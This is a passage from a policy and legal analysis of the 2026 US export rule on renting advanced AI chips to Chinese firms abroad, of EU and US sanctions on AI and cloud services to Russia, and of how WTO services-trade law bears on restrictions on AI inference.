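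This is a reasonable answer for training. Chips training one model must constantly exchange results, so a group of data centres doing this would be hard to present as separate. Inference is much easier to split, because each site can hold a complete copy of the model and answer requests without contacting the others. A 72-chip GB200 rack has enough memory for a model the size of Kimi K3. INF Tech's 32 racks could therefore sit in eight data centres with four racks each, all serving the same model and each below the threshold. On its busiest day in the published figures, DeepSeek's entire service could have run on three sites of 758 chips each.

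Such sites are probably linked if one operator runs them all and sends each request to whichever is least busy. But the customer could rent from eight unrelated operators and distribute the requests with its own software. No operator would then need to know that the other seven existed, and "knowledge" triggers the duty. Tang and Tran's working group had worried about the same trick with ten clusters. BIS could require operators to share customer lists, or add up everything that one customer rents anywhere, but either would demand much more information than the rule does now.

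It is also unclear whose use counts towards the total. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If BIS adds different customers' use together, a data centre with ten small, unrelated Chinese tenants could need a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That would make it easier to comply, but also easier to keep each part below the threshold. The firm says companies should send BIS comments on the threshold and how the total is calculated.

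### What the rule does not cover

A Chinese company can still rent any number of chips inside the United States, because sending a chip from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American authorities have more control over these data centres than over those in Johor, because they can search a building in Texas and order its owner to stop. But a lab that trains a model in Texas can copy the weights to China as easily as one that trains in Johor.

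The rule also largely leaves out customers who use an American closed model through its API, because they buy answers and have no control over the processors. Even if a model hosted in Malaysia gives its Chinese users "indirect" access to computing power, few of them would come near the threshold of 12 million TPP. Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign made about 1.6 million requests a day to Claude. At a thousand tokens per answer, that is around 2% of the tokens a cluster just under the threshold could generate, based on DeepSeek's figures. Claude may need several times as much computing power per token, but Alibaba would still be well below the threshold.

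In practice, the rule does not reach Chinese-made chips, even those made with American technology. A cloud company in Malaysia that fills a data centre with Huawei processors does not need Nvidia's cooperation and would lose little if BIS cut off its supply of American chips. This workaround is limited for now because the best Chinese chips are slower and in short supply. BIS has tightened a related control, making it harder for foreign chip factories to show that a Chinese customer's design falls outside the restrictions on AI chips.

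### A licence for five countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, based on the destination alone. For example, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a Malaysian bank for fraud detection, even if the bank has no Chinese customers. Another licence may be necessary if the chips later pass to a different company in Malaysia. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for countries in three of the EAR's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5.

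American-owned buyers are exempt from only the country requirement, and only if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. An American operator in Johor still needs a licence under the data-centre control if it supplies a Chinese lab above the threshold.

The two requirements deal with different problems. One is companies renting chips to Chinese labs while keeping the chips in Malaysia, and the other is smugglers shipping them out of the country. The country licence mainly helps against smuggling, because BIS can examine the buyer before the chips are exported.

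### Services that already existed

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". That sounds more like a threat to withhold new chips than a fine, and it would be a much greater worry for an operator that plans to expand than for one that has all the chips it wants. The public can comment until 19 January, so operators will have to prepare their applications before BIS has had much chance to change the rule.

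Whether these services were legal in the first place is now in dispute. Wiley says that before November, American export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips required a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

Part of the trouble comes from a November 2023 requirement for a licence to send chips to companies with a Chinese parent. In the new rule, BIS describes this requirement as covering exports "for" such companies. Indosat reportedly bought its servers after signing up INF Tech as a customer, so they could be considered "for" Indosat, which owns them, or "for" INF Tech, which uses them. If "for" is read broadly enough to include the user, the seller may have needed a licence all along. But BIS also calls its new control "a logical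 extension of existing controls", and the old requirement would not need extending if it already covered renting. The narrower reading seems better, at least where the operator is a real business that could have found other tenants.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, sellers might have concluded that the requirement had gone too. BIS said in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The guidance also let data centres keep using, until further notice, chips that had arrived without a required licence.

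Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* points out that this reprieve covered only "bona fide" operators. BIS also drew attention to its procedure for companies to report their own violations, which the law firm takes as a possible sign that old transactions will get more scrutiny. For an operator with a large Chinese tenant, applying for a licence may be the only way to keep the customer, but the application could show BIS which past shipments to investigate.

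### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed 4E091, the control-list entry that the framework had created for the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS kept some of the surrounding provisions, including its claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made chips worldwide.

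The repeal of 4E091 changes little in practice, since BIS never enforced it. An American developer does not need a licence under that entry to copy a closed model to servers in Ireland, though the general rules on dangerous recipients and uses still apply. But the repeal makes American policy look uneven, because the Johor operator needs a licence for the chips while the model that runs on them, which might be more valuable, has no entry of its own.

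### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS control a foreign user's remote access to an item over a network, including through a cloud service. BIS would no longer need a shipment or a change of use to impose a condition. For example, it could require a licence for a Chinese lab to use chips in Texas.

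Eleven months later, the bill was still not law. Nanos and colleagues listed it on 4 December among the legislation "on the way".

The November rule has made the bill less urgent, because BIS can now regulate the biggest foreign rentals without the bill. The American data centres are the main issue left for Congress, along with the legal risk that an operator could argue it remains the end user of its own chips, whoever rents them. A clear statute would rule out that argument.

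The bill matters more for hosted models, depending on what its final text counts as an "item". If the term covers only things with an entry on the control list, a closed model's weights would not qualify under an entry of their own, now that 4E091 is gone. If it covers everything subject to the EAR, BIS would have a much firmer basis for an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June. Congress could easily create that power while thinking mainly about chips. If it means to cover only rented hardware, it should therefore state that in the bill. If it means to cover models, it should at least define which ones and require BIS to publish its reasons.

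### The case for and against

Supporters of controlling rentals argue that a company that cannot buy Blackwell chips should not be able to do the same training run by paying to use chips that someone owns in Jakarta. In their view, if renting stays open, the chip controls mostly change who owns the chips and earns the rental income.

The case for licensing shipments to Southeast Asia rests on evidence of smuggling. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, roughly the equivalent of a million H100s. They also point to public trade figures, in which China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China counts imports by where they were made, while Taiwan counts exports by where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures.

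That alone does not establish smuggling, because the figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices the authors cite are better evidence. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is about the price of an AI server and far more than that of an ordinary one. But the average price jumped in 2026, the year the United States began considering licences for the H200, so some of those expensive servers may have been legal. The statistics make large-scale smuggling likely, but the authors go too far when they call it undeniable.

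The rule has quickly disrupted business. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that Dell and Supermicro have told customers there they cannot deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. AIAIAI.FYI, summarising the same analysis, puts the cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. Some of this business will return once BIS starts issuing licences.

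Cloud companies can fairly complain that BIS has asked them to trace the ultimate parent of every large customer, watch for links between sites and distinguish recommender systems from language models, and that the rule took effect before anyone could comment on it. There is also some doubt about who is in charge. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to explain the terms and decide the licences.

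The host countries have a different grievance, because a Malaysian company must now wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same country does not need, even if the Malaysian company has no Chinese customers. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in a market that Malaysia hoped its own firms would share. It may also raise questions under WTO rules on trade in goods. BIS has warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system, so governments in the region have reason to police their data centres even if they object to the rule.

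A host government that wants to object may find China a more willing ally than it would like. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to adapt by training their models at home and running them abroad. The threshold makes that a sensible plan, because the labs could train on the chips they have in China and rent a few hundred chips at a time near their foreign customers without seeking BIS's permission.

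## Banning a service through sanctions

Sanctions law can forbid a service itself, whereas the November rule controls a rental service through the chips it runs on. Export controls apply only when an item is transferred, so lawyers spent the summer of 2026 arguing over whether the user of a hosted model receives anything. A sanctions ban requires only a provider under the government's authority and a customer in the forbidden group. If the ban names the service, a company in Virginia breaks it by answering a prompt from a Moscow factory, even if the model's weights never leave Virginia.

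In the United States, the power to ban a service through sanctions comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and people after declaring a national emergency. IEEPA is separate from the statute behind the export rules and in some respects broader. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it covers foreign-exchange transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest.

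### Three bans on Russia

The European Union banned the supply of certain business software to Russia in December 2023, as the European Commission's *Software* (2024) explains. Six months later the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most American sanctions, announced a ban on related cloud and IT services in its *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071*. The EU added AI and high-performance computing in October 2025 with its 19th sanctions package, set out in the Council of the EU's *Verordnung (EU) 2025/2033 des Rates* (2025).

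| | EU ban on business software | US ban on IT and cloud services | EU ban on AI and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 December 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 25 November 2025 |
| Whom it binds | EU nationals, people in the EU, companies established there | US persons anywhere, and anyone supplying from the United States | As for EU software |
| Customers | The Russian government and organisations established in Russia | Any person located in Russia | As for EU software |
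| What it forbids | Supplying software for managing a company or for design and manufacturing | IT consultancy and design; support and cloud services for similar software | Access to AI models and to platforms for training, tuning or running them; high-performance and quantum computing |
| Who can permit exceptions | National authorities | OFAC | National authorities |

### The American ban

Whether the American ban covers a cloud service depends on what the software is for. The ban covers programs for managing supply chains, customers and projects, and for designing buildings and machine parts. Under guidance from OFAC (2024), an American company may not sell a Russian company a cloud subscription to business-planning software, or send it a patch for its design software. It may sell the same company a cloud system for electronic health records, which is not on the list of covered software.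 Free public email, internet access and virtual private networks also remain lawful.

AI models are not on the list either. A Russian manufacturer's ordinary subscription to a hosted language model is therefore probably outside the cloud part of the ban, unless the model comes built into listed software. (Separate sanctions forbid Americans to deal with particular blocked Russian companies and people at all.)

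The consultancy part is harder to apply to AI. OFAC's definition of IT design includes writing the code for a custom application, which is what a hosted coding agent does. If a Russian retailer asks a model to build its sales website, the provider could be seen as designing the site or as supplying a tool that the retailer uses to design it. OFAC's examples involve people and firms hired to do the work, which supports treating the model as a tool, but OFAC wrote them in 2024, when models did much less of the work on their own.

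The Commerce Department introduced a matching licence requirement for the software itself, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. Export control then covered copies sent to Russia, while sanctions covered the hosted version. OFAC confirms that Americans may provide a program as a cloud service to Russia if Commerce allows its export there, or would allow it if the program came under Commerce's rules. In June 2026, by contrast, the government tried to use export control for both copies of Anthropic's models and hosted access to them.

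The ban also exempts services to Russian companies that Americans own or control, and services that help other non-Russian owners close or sell their Russian businesses. Anyone else needs a licence from OFAC. Some standing licences require no application, including one for certain agricultural and medical activities and one for services connected with internet communication.

### The European ban on AI services

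The EU rule explicitly covers inference, a service that is hard to describe in the terms of American export law. Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) describes the banned AI services as those that give "access to models or platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". (The German version mistakenly has "Interferenz", meaning interference, instead of "Inferenz".) The Commission's guidance of January 2026 makes it fairly clear that the ban includes hosted models. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* summarises the guidance as covering language models, image and video generators and specialised models, whether customers reach them through an API, a cloud platform or something similar.

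The guidance treats access to a hosted model separately from access to a platform for training or running one, as Baker McKenzie's *EU Issues New FAQ Guidance on Nord Stream Transaction Ban* also notes, so a European host cannot avoid the ban by letting a Russian customer supply its own model. But the emphasis on hosting suggests that a European developer may still publish open weights, even though Russians will download them.

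The computing ban is much less selective than BIS's November rule. It sets no minimum quantity, so it appears to cover a Russian company that rents one graphics processor for an afternoon, whereas BIS allows a data centre to supply Chinese companies with hundreds of advanced chips before anyone needs a licence. The ban also applies wherever the chips come from, so a Dutch operator that filled its data centre with Huawei processors could not rent them to a Russian bank, although it would face little risk from BIS.

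The European rule is narrower in that it covers organisations but not private individuals. A student in Kazan can apparently buy a subscription from a French AI company that her employer cannot. The omission looks deliberate, since the same regulation restricts cryptocurrency services for Russian nationals and residents as well as organisations.

The EU restricts services to the Russian government more broadly, requiring European companies to get prior approval to provide any service that the regulation does not already restrict.

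Most exceptions to the AI ban require an application to a national authority, which can approve a service for reasons such as:

- humanitarian work, or civil-society work that directly promotes democracy or human rights in Russia;
- the operation of infrastructure, hardware or software essential to health, safety or the environment;
- the exclusive use of a Russian company that a business from the EU or a partner country owns or controls;
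- Russians' contributions to international open-source projects, if the service is strictly necessary for them.

The open-source ground also applies to restricted business software, but not to most other banned services. Software suppliers can respond to a public-health emergency or natural disaster without approval, but AI providers must apply for it. A European-owned factory in Russia also needs an approval that an American-owned one gets automatically under the US ban. The burden may be lighter in practice. VATupdate, a tax-news service, reports that national authorities can approve a group of similar services for one Russian customer together, and that Germany's export office has issued a general approval for some dealings under the same article.

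AI providers had about a month to prepare. Ashurst notes that some of the package's other service bans applied immediately.

### Customers behind customers

All three bans cover indirect supply, but a customer is not banned just because its parent company is Russian. Under the European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a European provider may serve the Dubai subsidiary of a Russian bank unless the service is really for the benefit of the bank in Russia. OFAC also considers who ultimately benefits. BIS's chip rule is stricter, because it treats a Chinese lab's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese however the subsidiary uses the computing power.

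A ban based on who benefits from the service is fairer to a subsidiary with a real business of its own, but harder to enforce. A provider can look up a customer's parent company once, but to know who benefits from a model's answers, it would have to know what happens to them after delivery. The Commission lets software suppliers keep serving multinational clients that have Russian affiliates, but expects them to investigate if a client may be buying mainly for use in Russia.

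Guidance on the older Iran sanctions suggests how closely a cloud company must check what its services are used for. OFAC (2024) says a cloud provider need not examine each Iranian end user's purpose when its non-Iranian customer offers those users news websites or certain virtual private networks. If the customer supplies payroll software to Iran, however, OFAC expects the provider to check whether its own support is a banned export. By analogy, a company that hosts a model for a reseller would have more to check if the reseller sold engineering tools than if it ran a news site. But a general-purpose model can serve as an engineering tool for one prompt and a news source for the next.

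### What the bans have achieved

The rules and law firms' guides to them cover what a provider must stop selling. There is much less evidence on which providers stopped because of the bans, where their Russian customers went, and whether anyone has paid a penalty. Most of the existing evidence is about how easily Russia could replace the services.

Russia was a promising target for software bans because, according to FinIntegrity, it is particularly dependent on Western software for making weapons and extracting energy. A factory with years of drawings in one design program cannot easily switch to another, although it may be able to keep running an old copy without updates. This dependence makes it plausible that the bans caused harm, but does not show how much.

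AI access is easier to replace. In United24 Media's *Russia Proposes Restrictions on Foreign AI Models Like ChatGPT and Gemini*, the technology lawyer Kirill Dyakov says that Russian organisations could run China's Qwen or DeepSeek on their own infrastructure. This is his opinion about what is possible, and he doesn't say how many organisations have done it. But his opinion is consistent with how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones.

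Moscow is also trying to reduce its use of foreign AI for its own reasons, which will make the effect of sanctions harder to isolate. The proposal that Dyakov was discussing would restrict models that send Russians' data abroad. Russia's AI law sets conditions for home-grown large models. The law firm Pepeliaev Group lists components under an open-source licence among those conditions, which might leave room for Russian models built on Chinese ones. In March 2026 the government approved a plan for supercomputers and a research network, according to Interfax's *Russian govt approves roadmap for developing supercomputer infrastructure* (2026). Russia would still have to obtain the chips, and computing power rented abroad is harder to replace than a chatbot.

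Most of the strongest closed models come from the United States, whose 2024 ban does not name AI. The EU's sanctions explicitly ban AI services, but the EU has few of the strongest models. Because the EU ban also binds American companies' subsidiaries there, it may matter more for their sales through Dublin than for any model developed in Europe.

### The Berman Amendment

American sanctions law has a limit that export law lacks. The Berman Amendment, a provision of IEEPA, stops the president from using that statute to directly or indirectly restrict trade in "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include films, photographs and news wire feeds. OFAC acknowledged this exemption when it announced the 2024 ban. The EU's ban on services has no equivalent exemption.

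Most of a model's answers are text or pictures, which is the first argument for protecting them. Legion argued in its lawsuit over the June order that Anthropic's Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials, but no court ruled on the point. The example of the wire feed also supports protection, because a newspaper subscribes to a feed before anyone has written the stories. So does the word "indirectly". In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions imposed on TikTok under IEEPA, partly because banning the app would have restricted the videos and other material its users shared.

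The Harvard essay, however, describes the exemption as one for preexisting material, and a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. Using a model is closer to hiring a consultant than to buying a book. OFAC already treats technical advice and custom code as services, even though consultants deliver both as text. If delivery as text were enough to qualify for the exemption, the ban on IT consultancy would cover almost nothing. An AI agent that logs in to a customer's system and repairs a database is even further from publishing.

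The amendment also does not protect exports that the government already controls on certain national-security, nonproliferation or antiterrorism grounds. It would probably not protect a model's instructions for building a controlled intrusion tool, for example.

The argument against protection is stronger for agents and custom work than for a chatbot that explains history or summarises the news. An American ban limited to dangerous assistance would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on all access to a model. Published weights may have the best claim to protection, because they are a finished work that anyone can copy.

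### Using sanctions against a dangerous capability

Sanctions give a government that is worried about what a model can do a clear legal basis for restricting the provider, without having to show that a prompt released technology or that a file crossed a border. The EU has already written a sanctions ban for hosted models. Providers can read that ban before they sign a contract, whereas Anthropic could not read the June 2026 order before signing its contracts.

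The European ban depends on the customer and the country. A French provider may not help a Moscow bakery translate its menu, even with a small, harmless model. The ban does not stop the same provider from selling a powerful hacking model to a criminal in a country that is not under sanctions. A Russian intelligence officer with a false identity and a foreign payment card can also get access unless the provider's identity checks detect him.

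A government could write a narrower ban. The EU already defines restricted software by function in an annex to the regulation, and could list AI models there by their results on dangerous tasks. The EU would then face all the problems of testing, and would still have to name the countries or people it wanted to exclude. New EU sanctions also need the agreement of every member state, so the EU would be slow to respond to a newly released model.

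The US government can act faster, but OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter that BIS can send to a single company. IEEPA is also not a natural basis for a worldwide ban. The Harvard essay finds an existing emergency order on foreign threats to American communications technology a poor fit, because the order concerns imports and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. A ban on serving Canadian hospitals would be difficult to justify on those terms, and harder to bring within the WTO's security exception than a ban on serving Russian arms makers.

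Sanctions are therefore better suited to denying AI to a hostile state's companies than to controlling a capability that anyone might misuse. To limit hacking, a government could ban service to named military and intelligence bodies and their suppliers, and rely on the provider's safeguards for everyone else.

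## Checking a restriction against services-trade law

A ban that is lawful under a country's own sanctions or export statute may still break the country's promises to other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). For services, a government can easily break WTO rules by keeping foreign inference out of its market, but it may break hardly any by stopping its own companies from selling inference abroad. The rules for goods forbid most restrictions on exports as well as imports, so the American rule on chip exports needs a legal defence that a ban on serving foreign customers might not.

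A lawyer checking a restriction would ask, in this order:

1. Does the restriction concern goods or services?
2. If it concerns services, which sector does inference belong to?
3. What did the government promise for that sector under mode 1, when the service arrives from another country?
4. Does the restriction break a duty to admit foreign suppliers or to treat them equally?
5. If it does, does an exception excuse it?

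### Goods or services

Chips are goods, so they fall under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). An answer sent from a server in Virginia to a customer in Toronto looks like a service, which falls under GATS. A copy of a model's weights is harder to classify. If a Chinese developer ships a server to Addis Ababa with the model already installed, customs officers treat the shipment as goods. But WTO members have never agreed on whether a downloaded copy of the same model is a good or a service. In the late 1990s the United States suggested that the goods rules might suit digital products better, while the European Union insisted that anything delivered electronically was a service.

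Article XI of GATT bans almost all export restrictions on goods except duties and taxes, while GATS, which covers services, has no such general ban. If a hosted model counted as goods, the US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic would have broken Article XI unless an exception applied.

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that classifying all generative AI as goods is "legally and strategically untenable". Liu and Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance* (2020) finds that the boundary between goods and services is blurred, and gives robot lawyers as one example. The best argument for classifying AI as goods concerns model weights, which a customer can keep and copy much like software on a disc, which customs authorities treat as goods. A customer of a hosted model receives only answers, so hosted inference is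 much more likely to be a service, even if a panel were to classify downloaded weights as goods.

*Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021), a book chapter on how WTO law applies to AI, argues that GATS covers government measures affecting services, regardless of the technology that delivers them. It rejects some sceptics' view that a treaty from 1995 cannot cover AI. It cites a dispute in which China denied that its promises on audiovisual products extended to electronic distribution. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from dispute panels, ruled against China and did not think it mattered whether such distribution had been feasible when China joined the WTO.

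### Computer service or medical service

Governments made their GATS commitments sector by sector, and many used a 1991 United Nations product list that has no entry for AI. A hosted model could be classified as a data-processing service or under the sector of the task it performs.

*Artificial Intelligence and Trade* uses the example of a phone app that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, so a foreign developer would want the app classified there. But under the UN list the more specific description takes priority, and the chapter concludes that the app is a health service. A country that had opened data processing but not health care could therefore keep the app out. In a dispute over electronic payments in China, a WTO panel doubted that it was easy to tell which of two descriptions was more specific. It reached a similar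 result by placing a combined service under the entry that described the whole.

A general-purpose model is harder to classify, because the same API can assess a lesion and then translate a menu. It makes more sense to classify the provider by what it sells than by the task, since otherwise its sector would change with each prompt and governments could not know what they had promised. An API sold to programmers for any purpose is data processing, while a diagnostic app built on that API is a health service, even if the model produces the entire diagnosis. In 2007, a group of WTO members proposed a similar distinction between a computer service and the service delivered through it, such as banking. The EU has since put that distinction into several of its trade agreements.

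Renting processors is the easiest to classify because the 1991 list includes "time-sharing services", the old name for selling computer time, under data processing.

The classification can also protect a model that a foreign company uses inside its own service. According to the chapter, a country that has committed to opening medical diagnosis to foreign providers should not be able to make them use domestic AI, because that would make the commitment worth much less.

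*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis by Soprana (2022), names classification as one of several factors that affect how tightly GATS binds a government's AI policy. Another is "likeness", because members owe equal treatment only to like services. A government might argue that a closed model with strong safeguards is not "like" one that will attempt a network attack when asked. That argument seems reasonable for hacking, but much less so for harmless tasks that both models perform, such as translating menus.

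### What a government has promised

Few GATS duties apply to every service. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives equal treatment of other countries and transparency as the main ones. The rest depend on each member's schedule, a list of the sectors it has opened and on what terms. The treaty text in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* sets out three duties that matter most here:

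- Most-favoured-nation treatment (MFN): a member must treat services and suppliers from one WTO member no worse than like ones from any other country. This applies whether or not the member has opened the sector, unless it listed an exemption.
- Market access: in a sector it has opened, a member may not limit the number of suppliers or the quantity of service, unless its schedule reserves the right.
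- National treatment: in a sector it has opened, a member must treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than its own, apart from any conditions in its schedule.

A member's schedule has a separate entry for each mode of supply. "None" means that the member keeps no limits on that mode, and "Unbound" means that it has made no commitment. The United States and the EU both entered "None" for mode 1 (cross-border supply) in computer services, long before companies sold AI inference by the token.

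### A ban as a quota of zero

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with an online betting industry, challenged American laws against remote gambling in 2003. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" and written "None" for mode 1. It argued that gambling counted as sporting, so it had never opened the gambling market.

The WTO Appellate Body ruled in April 2005 that the United States had committed to opening its gambling market. The American schedule of commitments followed a standard list of sectors, based on the UN list, that puts gambling under other recreational services rather than sporting ones. The United States had apparently made this commitment without meaning to, so a government drafting an AI restriction can't assume that it is free to act just because its negotiators never thought about AI.

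The United States also pointed out that GATS forbids limits on suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas", and its laws contained no numbers. The Appellate Body answered that zero has the characteristics of a number. The negotiators' guidelines supported this, since they gave a nationality requirement for suppliers as an example of a limit equivalent to a zero quota. The ruling also left in place a finding that banning a single means of cross-border delivery is enough to count as such a limit. On that basis, a country that has fully opened data processing under mode 1 could not defend a ban on foreign APIs by pointing out that foreign companies may still open a local data centre.

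Many trade lawyers dislike the Appellate Body's reasoning. *A Gambling Paradox*, a 2007 article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that a ban which applies regardless of origin is not a quota. Other critics see such a ban as ordinary domestic regulation, closer to a building code than to an import limit. They have a point. Under the ruling, if a country with an open health sector banned all remote AI diagnosis, domestic and foreign, because the models made too many mistakes, it would have to justify the ban as though it had shut out only foreign suppliers. But a panel would probably start from the ruling.

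The United States had more success with its defence. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, given American concerns about money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The panel had faulted the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua first, but the Appellate Body reversed this because talks that might produce nothing were not a real alternative to the bans. The United States still lost on one point, because the Appellate Body found that it had not shown that its bans applied equally to domestic and foreign suppliers. Another American statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

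Winning the case did Antigua little good, because the United States kept its ban. In 2007 the United States began withdrawing its commitment on gambling, which GATS permits if a member gives three months' notice and negotiates compensation with the members affected. Arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year.

### Three restrictions compared

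| | Licence to export chips | Ban on serving foreign customers | Block on foreign inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | BIS's November 2026 rule | The June order to Anthropic; the EU ban on AI services to Russia | Russia's proposed limits on foreign AI models |
| Agreement | GATT, and possibly GATS as well | GATS | GATS |
| Main duties | No export restrictions other than duties and taxes; equal treatment of destinations | Few that protect a foreign customer | MFN; market access and national treatment if the country has opened the sector |
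| Likely breach | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the country has fully opened the sector under mode 1 |
| Defence | Security (GATT Article XXI) | Possibly none needed | Public order, health or privacy (GATS Article XIV), or security (Article XIV *bis*) |

#### Chips

Article XI of GATT mentions export licences, so a discretionary licence for chips is a restriction even if BIS grants most applications. Governments still restrict exports, and Development Asia's *Protecting and Enhancing Multilateral Rules on Export Restrictions* notes that national security is among the reasons WTO members have given. The November rule also requires a licence for Malaysia but not for some other countries, which raises a question under GATT's MFN rule. China began a WTO case against the earlier American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject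 for WTO dispute settlement.

The rule may also fall under GATS, since WTO rulings allow one measure to come under both agreements. A data-centre operator in Johor is a Malaysian service supplier and could complain that the United States treats it worse than a Japanese competitor. Other members evidently see some connection with services. According to the WTO's *Services bodies discuss digital payments, LDC participation and trade trends* (2026), the Council for Trade in Services reviewed a concern about American semiconductor measures at its meetings between 30 November and 4 December.

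#### Foreign customers

GATS covers exports of services in principle, because it applies to any measure affecting trade in services. But its MFN, market-access and national-treatment rules protect the "services and service suppliers of any other Member". When the United States stops Anthropic from answering a law firm in Toronto, both the service and the supplier are American. The law firm is a customer, which these rules don't protect. The United States could therefore bar sales to Canadian customers, allow sales to British ones, and still comply with MFN.

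In *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services*, Adlung (2014) says that GATS leaves governments more room to restrict exports than GATT does. This extra room is limited, because Adlung also notes two rulings that applied GATS to export restrictions in some circumstances.

GATS may limit how a country can restrict foreign-owned companies operating there. If a French developer serves Canada from a subsidiary in Virginia, GATS treats the subsidiary as a French supplier, and the United States may have promised not to cap the subsidiary's output. The EU's ban on AI services to Russia raises the question of whether the EU made a similar promise that covers American companies' subsidiaries in Dublin.

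A customer may also be a supplier. After 26 June, only approved American organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5. A Canadian security company competing with one of them for American clients could have argued that the order put it at a disadvantage in the American market, which national treatment forbids in an open sector. GATS exempts measures that limit the "inputs" of a service from one of the market-access rules, but not from national treatment. The link between the order and the lost clients would be hard to prove, but the argument is still better than a general complaint about losing access. Nobody appears to have brought such a case.

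#### Foreign inference

A country that blocks foreign-hosted models has the most rules to check. If it has fully opened data processing under mode 1, a complete block counts as a quota of zero under the gambling ruling and breaks that commitment. If it lets domestic companies offer the same service, it probably breaks national treatment too. If it has made no commitment on data processing, it may block every foreign model, but the MFN rule still prevents it from admitting American models while blocking Chinese ones that count as "like" services.

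These three duties do not apply when a public agency buys a service for its own use, so a ministry can refuse to use foreign models even if the country must allow their sale to everyone else.

### Public order, health and privacy

Article XIV of GATS lets a member depart from its obligations when necessary for purposes that include protecting public morals, public order, and human life and health, and securing compliance with otherwise lawful rules on fraud, privacy or safety. A footnote limits the public-order ground to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much trade it restricts, and asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

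A government that blocked a foreign model for helping people attack hospitals could easily show an important aim, but it would find it harder to rule out alternatives. The provider could say that request filters or account checks would give the same protection, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier in June. The government would then need evidence that the filters fail too often.

Even a necessary measure must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or serve as disguised protectionism. Italy's privacy regulator would be in a fairly strong position. It acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but it had also stopped ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, so it could show that it had treated Chinese and American services alike. A country that blocked foreign models over hacking would be in a weaker position if it let local companies host open-weight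 models that were equally capable of hacking. National rules on where data may go also depend heavily on this article.

### Security claims

The security exceptions in the two agreements are nearly identical. They let a member take any action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. For services, Article XIV *bis* lists nuclear materials, services that directly or indirectly provision a military establishment, and war "or other emergency in international relations".

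Governments long disagreed about whether anyone could review such a claim. A WTO panel first ruled on the question in 2019, in Russia–Traffic in Transit. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Russia said that only it could judge its security needs. The panel decided that a government may define its own security interests in good faith and choose how to protect them. But the panel would check for itself whether there was an emergency and whether the measure was plausibly connected to the stated interest. Russia won easily because it had been in conflict with Ukraine since 2014.

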